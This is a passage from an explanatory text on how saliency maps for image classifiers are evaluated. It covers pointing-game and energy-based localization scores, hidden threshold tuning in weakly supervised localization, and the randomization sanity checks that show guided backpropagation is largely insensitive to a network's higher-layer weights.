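| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row gives the score for always pointing at the center, which is 69.5 percent on the VOC photographs. The gradient map's 79.3 percent is therefore only about a third of the way from this baseline to a perfect score. On CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, LRP scored 68.1 percent, below the baseline. The difference between the methods and the baseline is clearer on the difficult subset and on COCO.

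The contrastive version scored higher in the pointing game on every network and both collections. Zhang and colleagues then scored boxes on ImageNet, also with GoogLeNet, and the contrastive version was wrong for 57.0 percent of photographs, compared with 38.7 percent for the plain version. They explained that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but too little for a box. Both scores are meant to measure localization, but they rank the two methods in opposite orders. The choice of score therefore determines whether a map of a dog's face or a map of the whole dog counts as better, and neither score depends on whether the network used the face or the whole dog.

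Zhang and colleagues' examples show the same difficulty. In one photograph, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet. They listed this as a typical failure and explained that the network wrongly focused on the faucet because faucets and sinks often occur together. If so, the map correctly showed the network's mistake, but the pointing game counts the map as a miss. In another picture, the map for "father" concentrated on the child. They treated this map as a discovery, a sign that the network's concept of a father depends on the presence of a child.

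### Counting the saliency inside the box

One point is a small part of a map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced it with the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the box, and called this the energy-based pointing game:

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j) \in \text{box}} L^c_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j) \notin \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}$$

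The score is the share of the total value of L, the map for class c, that falls inside the box. If the values inside the box add up to 30 and those outside to 20, the score is 60 percent. A map no longer passes just because its highest value happens to fall inside the box, and speckle across the background lowers the score.

The object fills most of the picture in many ImageNet photographs, so Wang and colleagues removed those in which it takes up more than half. They kept only photographs with a single box for the class and drew 500 at random. On VGG-16, the gradient map scored 41.3 percent, SmoothGrad 42.4, integrated gradients 44.7, Grad-CAM 48.1, Grad-CAM++ 49.3 and their own Score-CAM 63.7. They left out guided backpropagation because it "works similar to an edge detector".

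The Score-CAM paper gives no baseline for these scores. A map with the same value everywhere would score the average share of the picture that the boxes cover, which is at most 50 percent for the selected photographs. Without the exact number, one can't tell whether the gradient map's 41.3 percent is above that baseline, or by how much. Score-CAM's lead over the other methods doesn't depend on the baseline, since all of them were tested on the same 500 photographs.

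### Two examples with numbers

Suppose boxes cover 60 percent of each image in a collection. A point chosen at random then scores about 60, and a uniform map scores exactly 60 in the energy-based version. The 15-pixel margin raises the random point's score further. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a centered square box that covers 60 percent of the area has sides of about 174 pixels. Adding 15 pixels on each side increases its coverage to about 83 percent, so a random point scores about 83. The margin enlarges small boxes proportionally more. A 40 by 40 pixel box grows to 70 by 70, about three times its original area. A pointing score therefore means little without the scores of a random point and the center point on the same images.

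Baselines account for hits that happen by chance, but even with them, localization scores, like viewers' ratings, favor a method that always marks the object over one that is faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier uses the object in 70 of 100 images and the background in the other 30. A perfectly faithful method would score about 70, while a program that finds the object without consulting the classifier would score 100. Adjusting the faithful method until it scores 80 would make at least about ten of its maps wrong.

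Dabkowski and Gal at first always gave their masking model the correct class during training, and it learned to ignore the class and mask whatever object dominated the picture. They fixed this by giving it a wrong class 30 percent of the time and penalizing any mask it then produced. A test on photographs with one dominant object and a known label might not have revealed the problem.

A score of 70, like a strange-looking map, may be due to the method, the network or both. We can use it to judge one only if we have independent evidence about the other.

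### Do classifiers use the object?

The usual defense of localization scores is that strong classifiers often do use the object. There is some evidence for it. Dabkowski and Gal cut a rectangle out of each photograph, gave only that rectangle to GoogLeNet, and computed

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

where a is the rectangle's share of the picture's area and p is the probability that GoogLeNet gave to the correct class. A low value means that a small rectangle was enough. Hand-drawn boxes scored 0.284, the masking model 0.318, Excitation Backprop 0.415, the gradient map 0.451, the center rectangle 0.645 and the whole photograph 1.366. People drew the boxes with no knowledge of GoogLeNet, and the boxes still contained its evidence in a more concentrated form than any of the saliency maps did. For a typical ImageNet photograph, then, a map that falls entirely outside the box is probably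 a bad map. The test doesn't show that GoogLeNet ignores the background when it is there, since a network can recognize a cropped bear and still rely on the snow in the full picture.

Scoring also takes little work and is reproducible. Two laboratories with the same maps and boxes get the same number, whereas viewers' ratings can differ. Scoring also doesn't require altering the photograph. Tests that cover parts of a picture can accidentally add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch that the classifier may take for grass, which raises the score of "giraffe". The difficult subset of the pointing game also helps expose maps that ignore the requested class, because its photographs include other objects and such maps will often point at the wrong one. When Zhang and colleagues applied their contrastive subtraction to DeconvNet, its score on the difficult VOC photographs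 rose from 49.4 to 67.7 percent. Plain Excitation Backprop has a related weakness, since its map changes little with the class. User studies are needed to determine how well any of these scores predict what people can do with a map.

The defense is weakest where training photographs link a class with its surroundings, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on localization in a simplified case. They assume that each patch of a photograph shows one kind of thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky, and that a map gives each patch the exact probability that a photograph containing it is labeled "duck". Even with these exact probabilities, a threshold can separate the duck from its background only if every part of the duck is at least as strong a sign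 of "duck" as every part of the background.

Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and few feet. Suppose that 80 percent of water patches come from duck photographs but only 50 percent of feet patches do, since other birds have feet too. The correct map then gives water 0.8 and feet 0.5, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks, which lowers the value of water. If it falls to 0.4, a threshold of 0.45 works. This changes the data and the classifier but not the rule for making the map. The original map localized ducks badly because it correctly reflected how often water appeared with the duck label.

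A good localization score doesn't require a good classifier, either. Wang and colleagues observed that Score-CAM could find objects even when applied to a VGG-16 with 22.0 percent accuracy. The map became more focused after further training raised the accuracy to 90.1 percent. A map can therefore highlight the object in a photograph that the network misclassifies, showing a viewer where the object is but not why the network failed.

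### Tuning on the boxes

Researchers in weakly supervised localization wanted to find whole objects, so they saw it as a flaw that CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part. Many later methods changed the network's training so that it would use more of the object. Hide-and-Seek deletes random patches from the training photographs. ACoL and ADL erase the regions on which the network relies most. CutMix pastes patches from one photograph into another, and SPG trains the network on rough foreground masks that the network itself has produced. Papers reported steady gains, and between CAM and ADL, the share of bird photographs with the right class and a good box rose from 49.4 to 62.3 percent. On ImageNet, it rose from 43.6 to 48.7 percent.

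Choe and colleagues argued that much of this progress came from tuning. Every method has settings, and most researchers had chosen them using the bounding boxes they were supposed to do without. The amount of this hidden help varied between groups. One had picked its threshold after "observing a few qualitative results", and others had compared settings on the test photographs.

A method can appear to localize better only because of the threshold. If a map has the value 1.0 on a dog's face, 0.3 on its body and 0.15 on its tail, CAM's usual threshold of 0.2 gives a box without the tail. Taking the square root of every value changes them to 1.0, 0.55 and 0.39, so the same threshold now gives a box around the whole dog. The order of the pixels hasn't changed, and a threshold of 0.1 on the original map would have given the same box. Choe and colleagues found that some later methods spread their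 maps more widely than CAM does, but don't improve the box much at the best threshold.

They therefore gave every method the same help: a separate set of photographs with boxes or outlines, about 10 per class for ImageNet, 5 for the birds and 25 for a new benchmark from the OpenImages collection. They tried 30 random settings for each method, chose the best on this set, and scored the maps in a way that doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. They also included a blob fixed at the center of the picture, and a "few-shot" model that trained directly on the extra boxes and outlines. The table gives averages over three kinds of network, with the five later methods shown as differences from CAM:

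| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Center blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| Few-shot model | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

None of the five beat CAM on average, and the few-shot model beat them all. If researchers need boxes anyway, they may do better to train on them openly than to use them for choosing settings. Choe and colleagues first published these findings in a conference paper, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), where they called the recent improvements "illusory". In the journal version, they wrote that the improvements "may be an overestimation of the actual advances". The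 milder wording seems fairer, because some combinations of method, network and photographs did improve on CAM, and the re-run used shorter training for at least one method whose published score they couldn't reproduce.

Hidden tuning remained an issue. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that scores fell significantly when they chose models by class labels alone and set thresholds from the image itself. Using substitute boxes instead of hand-drawn ones brought scores back to a comparable level.

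Zhang and colleagues used a held-out set to choose which layer to read their saliency maps from, separately for each network, and they tuned the box threshold for each method. Their procedure was open and gave each method a fair chance. But when someone tunes an explanation method until its maps fit the boxes, we learn less about the network from a good fit.

### Edges and regions

Choe and colleagues also scored several saliency methods on OpenImages against object outlines. GBP scored 54.2 and the plain gradient 54.8. Integrated gradients raised the plain gradient's score to 57.5, while SmoothGrad lowered the scores of both the gradient and GBP to about 45, below the center blob's 46.7. CAM scored highest, at 60.5.

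These scores came from blurred maps. Choe and colleagues treated the amount of blur as a setting and chose a very wide blur because it improved the scores. Zhang and colleagues had also slightly blurred the gradient, DeconvNet and LRP maps because it helped a little. Maps made of fine lines are at a disadvantage in these tests because an object's outline covers few of its pixels, and box and pixel scores also depend on covering the inside.

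Judging maps by sharpness favored edge-like ones such as GBP's, while judging them by localization favored region-like ones such as CAM's, and neither criterion settles which map is more faithful. The two criteria disagree most clearly on SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues had recommended for its visual coherence. Its averaging made the maps more attractive but worse at covering objects.

Integrated gradients averages maps over darker and darker copies of a photograph. Choe and colleagues found that averaging over more copies didn't improve GBP's score. They conjectured that GBP only highlights edges, which are the same in a dimmed copy, "rather than interprets the model decision". They noticed the lack of improvement because they had varied the method's settings, but the localization score itself placed GBP within a point of the true gradient.

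### Localization in 2026

Some recent work keeps localization and faithfulness apart. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, studied whether a network learns differently from captions than from class labels. They trained two copies of the same network on bird photographs, one on labels and one on written descriptions, and then trained both further on the same classification task. For localization they measured, among other things, the share of saliency on the background:

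$$F_{bg} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{background}} S(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} S(p)}$$

S is the saliency at pixel p. When the object mask is exact, this measure is the reverse of the energy-based pointing game. The researchers also measured how far saliency would have to move to match marked parts such as the beak and wings, so near misses are penalized less than distant ones. To test faithfulness, they masked the most and the least salient patches in turn and recorded the network's confidence. Scoring localization and faithfulness separately makes sense because they can diverge, as in a brain MRI study where localization improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

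The network trained on captions had less saliency on the background and more on the marked parts, and its confidence was more sensitive to the removal of salient patches, but its accuracy was no better. The saliency methods were the same for both networks, so the localization score described the networks. This is a sounder use of the score than ranking methods, provided the methods are faithful to both networks. Kibria and Lafond found the same pattern with two saliency methods and several random seeds, which makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one method. But one of the two, attention rollout, gives the same map for every class. They justified using it by noting that each photograph contains a single labeled object.

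Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, went a step further and made localization a training goal. They worked with vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, here after a passage of reasoning. Such models sometimes rely on the wording of the question and neglect the picture. Gong and colleagues collected 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture that matters for the answer. Their alignment score is the saliency inside the box divided by the saliency in the whole image, the same ratio as in the Score-CAM paper. The model writes several answers to a question, and the training procedure strengthens those with a higher reward:

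$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{saliency}}$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the third lies between 0 and 1. A correct answer in the right format with no saliency inside the box earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A wrong answer in the right format with all its saliency inside the box also earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. In practice most answers fall between these extremes, but the saliency map can add as much to the total as a correct answer.

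Gong and colleagues report that the training made the model's reasoning more faithful and interpretable and improved its performance on tasks. The better task performance is good evidence that the training helped, because it doesn't depend on the map. But they use "faithful" in a different sense, for reasoning that draws on the relevant part of the picture, which they measure by the alignment score. A model that answered from the background would count as unfaithful even if its map correctly showed the background. This is a reasonable goal for the model, since a person who asks about a street sign wants the answer to come from the sign.

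To keep training fast, Gong and colleagues count only each image patch's direct contribution to the next word and leave out the routes through other parts of the network. They concede that their maps "may not be the most faithful ones", but cite earlier work that found the indirect contributions to be minor. When they removed and restored salient pixels on a standard model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, their maps did as well as or better than the alternatives on most measures. But training against a map can change how faithful it is. The model can get a higher reward by using the boxed region more, or by moving its direct contributions into the box while information from elsewhere still arrives by the routes that the map leaves out. The alignment score rises in both cases, so the maps need a new faithfulness test on the trained model.

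## Randomization tests of saliency methods

Visual inspection and comparison with hand-drawn boxes both evaluate a saliency map against the photograph, with little reference to the network. In a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018, Adebayo and colleagues instead kept the photograph fixed and altered the network, either by replacing its weights with random numbers or by training it on wrong labels, and checked whether the map changed.

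### The reasoning behind the tests

A saliency method can be tested by comparing its maps for a trained network, such as one that recognizes birds, with its maps for an untrained network that has the same layers and random weights. If the maps are nearly the same, they can't show anything that differs between the two networks, such as which features the trained network relies on or why it makes a particular mistake. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a method is unsuitable for finding unusual examples in the data, describing the relationship the model learned between images and answers, or debugging the model.

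A saliency map can reasonably be required to change noticeably when the network's weights change, but the map of a random network need not be blank. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* rejects requiring a blank map as too strong. A convolutional network with random filters and a trained final layer reaches about 4 percent accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where guessing gets 0.1 percent. Random filters evidently pick up some useful structure, so a faithful map of a random network may show part of the photograph.

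The tests compare networks with the same architecture, so they can't show that a method ignores the architecture. For this reason, a reviewer asked Adebayo and colleagues to tone down some of their bolder claims and to write "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model". In the published paper, they concede that a map that doesn't depend on the weights might still be informative about the architecture, but they limit its use to tasks where that information is enough. It is rarely enough for debugging, because a good network and a broken one can have the same architecture.

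### Replacing the weights step by step

The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, in a widely distributed version whose five best guesses include the right label for 93.9 percent of ImageNet test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues randomized it from the top down, a procedure they called cascading randomization:

1. Compute the map for a photograph and a class with the trained network.
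2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Move down one block of layers, randomize that block too, and compute the map again. Everything above stays random.
4. Continue to the layer nearest the image, after which no learned weight remains.

The cascade took 17 stages and replaced the filter weights, biases and normalization parameters in each block.

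The first stage randomizes only the top layer. The layers below still detect beaks and feathers, but the "bird" score becomes an arbitrary mixture of features. A method that explains the score should therefore give a different map almost immediately.

In cascading randomization, a change in the saliency map at the tenth stage may come from the tenth block or from the nine randomized before it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others, to show how much a map depends on each layer.

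The researchers drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. They also repeated the tests on two much smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes in the same format. Before the researchers randomized the weights, the convolutional network classified 99.2 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, and the fully connected network 98.7 percent.

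### Measuring how similar two maps are

Looking at two maps side by side would have brought back the old problem of judging by eye, so Adebayo and colleagues also used four numerical measures. Two of them use the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when one sorts them by score:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps. The formula assumes that no two pixels tie. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it once with the signed scores and once with absolute values. With absolute values, a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.

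The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a window, here 5 pixels wide, over both maps and compares the average level, contrast and pattern inside it. The last measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions of the edges in each cell (a "histogram of oriented gradients", or HOG), and correlates the two records. Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and HOG only to the ImageNet maps, since both suit natural photographs better than digits on a black background.

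A similarity of 0.3 means little unless one knows what unrelated maps would score. They therefore compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and random noise with other random noise:

| Comparison | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and noise | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Integrated gradients and noise | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
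| Gradient times input and noise | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two noise maps, bell curve | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Two noise maps, even spread | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

Apart from one HOG value, every similarity score for noise is within 0.005 of zero, so a high similarity between a trained and a random network's maps is not an artifact of the measure. However, two maps of the same photograph may resemble each other because both follow its shapes, which noise lacks. The table doesn't show how similar two such maps would be if the methods behind them had nothing else in common.

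### Which maps changed

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights cumulatively from the top layer down, the gradient map and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation (GBP) maps stayed close to the original, both visually and by quantitative measures, while the higher layers were being randomized. Guided Grad-CAM behaved like GBP. Randomizing one layer at a time produced the same pattern.

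| Method | After randomizing the weights from the top | After training on shuffled labels (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | large change | looks random |
| SmoothGrad | large change, some noisy edges left | looks random |
| Grad-CAM | large change | looks random |
| Gradient times input | outline stays, signs scrambled | digit still visible |
| Integrated gradients | outline stays, signs scrambled | digit still visible |
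| GBP | little change until the lower layers | some change, digit still visible |
| Guided Grad-CAM | like GBP | digit still visible |

Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for passing, so deciding whether a method passes or fails takes some judgment. For example, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts SmoothGrad as passing, but observes that its map of a bird turns into something like a noisy edge drawing instead of dissolving into noise as the weights are randomized. GBP fails much more clearly, and so does Guided Grad-CAM, because it takes its fine lines from GBP.

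Randomizing only the top layers of Inception v3 destroys its ability to classify, judging by its reported accuracy. If the guided backpropagation (GBP) map next to each answer stayed the same, a user would have no sign that the answers had become worthless.

### Outlines that stay and signs that don't

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, the bird was still visible in the saliency maps for the bird photograph, and the rank correlation with absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

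A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and every derivative has size 1 in both networks, so that only the signs differ:

| Pixel value | Trained derivative | Trained score | Random derivative | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | +1 | 0.4 | +1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | +1 | 0.8 |

With absolute values, the two maps are identical and their rank correlation is 1. With signs, the pixels rank 3, 2, 4, 1 in the trained network's map and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the random network's map, a correlation of −0.2. The brightest pixel counts against the class in the trained network and for it in the random one, but it is equally bright in both maps when they show only absolute values.

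Real derivatives also vary in size, so the agreement is less perfect in practice. To see how much of the outline comes from the picture alone, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one picture by two different sets of random numbers and compared the products. They concluded that the picture's structure dominates. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where most of the picture is black and any black pixel gets a score of zero from either network. One of the paper's reviewers thought this was the real fault of methods that multiply by the input. Treating zero as special makes some sense for digits, where it means no ink, but the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from gray or white in a photograph.

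Whether integrated gradients failed the randomization test depended on whether its maps kept their signs. The signed values changed a lot when the model's weights were randomized, but the absolute values barely changed. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that taking absolute values makes maps of ImageNet photographs clearer, but this step discards the signs, which were the part of the map that responded to the weights. An engineer who chooses the clearer display for good practical reasons therefore ends up with the version that fails the test.

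The randomization test seems compatible with the completeness axiom, by which the scores of integrated gradients add up to the change in the output, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* sees a conflict between them. In a random network, the scores still add up to that network's output, and they can do so with any arrangement of signs. Completeness guarantees only that the total is correct, so a viewer can still mistake the outline of the bird for the explanation.

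### Training on shuffled labels

In the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of all the training pictures, so that one handwritten 0 might be labeled 7 and another 3. They trained a network as usual until it gave the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of those pictures. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

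They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps all changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke up into disconnected patches. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's maps from the two networks was almost zero.

GBP's maps changed somewhat this time, but they still marked most of the digit. A person who saw only the map from the network trained on random labels would probably accept it, since people would also point to the strokes of a 0 to explain why it is a 0. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input also kept the digit's shape, though many of their values changed sign, so they too could pass for real explanations of a network that had memorized random labels.

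The label test is weaker evidence than the weight test, as one of Adebayo and colleagues' reviewers explained. A network that memorizes pictures needs features that tell them apart, and the same features may help it recognize digits. The strokes are also the only part of an MNIST picture that varies much, so a memorizing network has little else to use. A faithful map could therefore mark the strokes both in a network trained on the true labels and in one that memorized random labels. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see some difference, and wanted more results on ImageNet. The objection doesn't apply to the weight test, because a network with random weights has memorized nothing.

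### An X-ray and a network that knows nothing

Adebayo and colleagues also tested GBP on a medical image. They trained an Inception v4 network on several thousand children's X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America contest, in which participants built models to estimate each child's age in months from the bones. They then computed a GBP map for one X-ray, replaced every weight in the network with a random value, and computed the map again. They described the two maps as "virtually indistinguishable".

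The example covers one picture and one method, so it adds little statistical evidence, but it shows how a saliency map could mislead a radiologist. A radiologist knows which bones indicate age, so a crisp map that traces the bones of the hand would suggest that the network uses them too. The random network's map would be just as reassuring, even though its estimate of the child's age is meaningless.

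### Comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector to show how a map can look convincing without a network. An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks places where brightness changes abruptly, using no training, classes or model. In a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, the differences between neighbors are 0, 0, 190 and 0, so the detector draws a line between the third and fourth pixels.

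The edge pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. For GBP and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph. The researchers suggested that some saliency methods in effect process images without using labels, much like edge detection or denoising, and attributed part of the resemblance to the way convolution works.

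"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also warned of confirmation bias. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photograph, and to a viewer who knows that the network answered "bird", the outline can seem to show the reason for that answer. But the edge detector doesn't use the network, so the outline would be the same if the network had answered "lamp".

The resemblance is weaker evidence than the randomization results. One of Adebayo and colleagues' reviewers noted that the maps only somewhat resembled the edge pictures and that the differences might reflect the model. Another found the resemblance unsurprising, because neural networks process edges and shapes, and asked for a numerical comparison. Both objections are fair, since a faithful map of a network that recognizes birds by their outline would also resemble an edge drawing. The edge detector shows that a map can look attractive and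 sensible without a model, but the evidence that GBP's maps mostly don't depend on the model comes from the randomization tests.

### The correction of 2020

The October 2018 version of the paper reported that GBP's maps did not change at all, however many layers the researchers randomized. In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the GBP experiments because of a bug and stated that the results and conclusions remained the same. In notes published with their code, they wrote that GBP is not completely invariant, because its map stays intact when the higher layers are randomized but is distorted when the lower layers are.

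Two years earlier, a reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper had asked about GBP, "Was the implementation correct?" The manuscript said that GBP sets activations to zero, but the method sets backward signals to zero. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the GBP maps pixel for pixel. They should have differed, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the GBP map by the Grad-CAM map and so must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. The reviewer still recommended the paper for its novelty and potential impact.

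The claim that the conclusions remained the same holds for the higher layers, which matter most here. Nearly every image classifier needs the edges and colors that the low layers detect, while the higher layers determine which features count toward which class. If someone copied a trained network twice and retrained only the higher layers of each copy, one copy could learn to recognize boats by their hulls and the other by the water. An explanation should reveal this difference, but a method that is insensitive to the higher layers would give nearly the same map for both.

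The abstract in the conference proceedings says that some saliency methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process", but the correction shows that this is too strong for GBP. The bone-age comparison also needs some caution, because it randomized every weight, including those of the lowest layers, and the code notes say GBP's map does change in that case. How much it changes is partly a matter of opinion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the earlier results were "even more extreme", but it describes the edges in the later figures as still clear at every stage, with only more noise toward the end.

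*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up from the same month as the correction, supports the narrower claim. It repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and found that GBP, DeconvNet and several related methods, including some forms of LRP, were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. It noted that this agreed with earlier findings, including those of Mahendran and Vedaldi from 2016. PatternNet, which estimates from data what signal each unit responds to, was among the methods that failed. A reviewer had asked for PatternNet in 2018 because its designers had tried to overcome the weaknesses of plain gradients.

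The older wording still appears in some work, such as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey. The survey reports that GBP's maps are visually "largely independent of the model's parameters" and that random weights give similar maps. This repeats the 2018 result, softened by "largely", but does not distinguish between higher and lower layers. The survey concludes, with suitable caution, that a map that hardly responds to the weights cannot, on its own, support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

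### What a pass doesn't prove

One can easily design a method that passes both tests but explains nothing about the network. For example, a method could add up all the weights of a network, use the sum to seed a random number generator, and output the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change in the weights would change the noise completely, so a network trained on shuffled labels would get different noise from one trained on true labels. This method would do better than the gradient map on every measure of similarity.

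Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests, but Draelos and Carin showed two years later that it can mark a region as supporting a class when that region lowered the class's score. The gradient map also passed, although it gives zero to a feature that matters when the network has saturated. Both maps depend on the network's weights but can still misrepresent how the network uses them.

Adebayo and colleagues' first reviewer made the same objection in 2018, writing that the tests can identify bad explanations but not "really good" ones, and that optimizing for them would not take the field much further. Yet the same reviewer had suggested presenting the tests as a single named metric that other papers could cite and optimize for. Another reviewer asked for a list of recommended methods. Adebayo and colleagues included no list in their published conclusion, where they describe the paper as a step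 toward more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also dispute how conclusive the methods' failures are, arguing that the choice of tasks confounded the results.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input to pass the randomization tests. It computes a map for every class and makes the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score for "bird" only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other scores become zero. With this change, the outline of the input largely disappeared from the maps when the researchers randomized the weights or shuffled the labels. Applying the same change to LRP removed much of the bird that had remained visible after several stages of randomization.

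Comparing classes is sensible, because a pixel that supports every class equally doesn't explain why the network chose one of them. But some of the improvement follows from arithmetic. In a random network with ten classes, each class is about equally likely to have the highest or the lowest score at a pixel, so a given class keeps roughly one pixel in five, scattered over the picture. With 1,000 classes, it keeps about one in 500. The outline therefore disappears from the random network's map, whether or not the trained network's map shows the pixels that the trained network used.

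## Why guided backpropagation reproduces the image

Guided backpropagation (GBP) and DeconvNet each produce nearly the same map for every class. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied DeconvNet, the gradient and a combination of the two as members of one family of reversed networks. They found that the picture obtained from a single neuron only partly shows what that neuron responds to. The picture depended less on the choice of neuron than on information saved from the forward pass, which is the same for every class. This information includes which units were active and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window.

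In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel used VGG-16 to make maps of a photograph of a tabby cat, for the predicted class and for several random classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the GBP and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. They also proved that, in a simple random network, the GBP map is approximately the input photograph.

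### What a random network sends back

Their simple network has an input, one layer of N filters followed by a ReLU, and a top layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the filters' responses. Each filter sees only a small patch of the photograph at a time. Write $y_j$ for patch j, $w_i$ for filter i, and $V_{ij}$ for the top weight that connects filter i at patch j to the class. All three methods then send back to each patch a weighted sum of filters:

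$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij})\, \tilde{w}_{ij}$$

The map consists of these sums, placed at the positions of their patches, added where patches overlap, and rescaled for display. The gradient uses $h(V) = V$, and GBP and DeconvNet use $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$. The sum covers only the active filters for the gradient and GBP, and all filters for DeconvNet.

Now draw every weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation c. For GBP, the argument takes four steps:

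1. With many filters, the sum is close to N times the average value of one term.
2. The top weights are independent of the filters, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.
3. The average of $\max(V, 0)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4c. It is positive because GBP has deleted the negative weights.
4. The active filters all point to the patch's side, since an active filter is one with a positive product with the patch. Their sideways parts cancel, and their average is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$, an arrow in the direction of the patch.

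Each patch of the output is therefore a multiple of the corresponding patch of the input, and together the patches reproduce the photograph. The result doesn't depend on the class, because the top weights of every class have the same average once their negative values are removed.

For the gradient, the average top weight is 0, so the systematic part is 0 and only chance fluctuations remain. Rescaling the map for display makes these fluctuations visible as noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, because the average of all the filters, active and inactive, is 0. Noise is a reasonable result for the gradient, since the network's weights are random.

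### The argument with eight filters

A drawing with eight filters in Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, makes the geometry easier to see, and one can put numbers to it. Let the photograph have just two pixels, with the values (1, 0). Eight filters of length 1 point in directions spaced evenly around a circle, at 22.5, 67.5 and so on up to 337.5 degrees. Four of them have a positive product with the input and are active. Give the two above the horizontal axis a top weight of +1 and the two below it −1:

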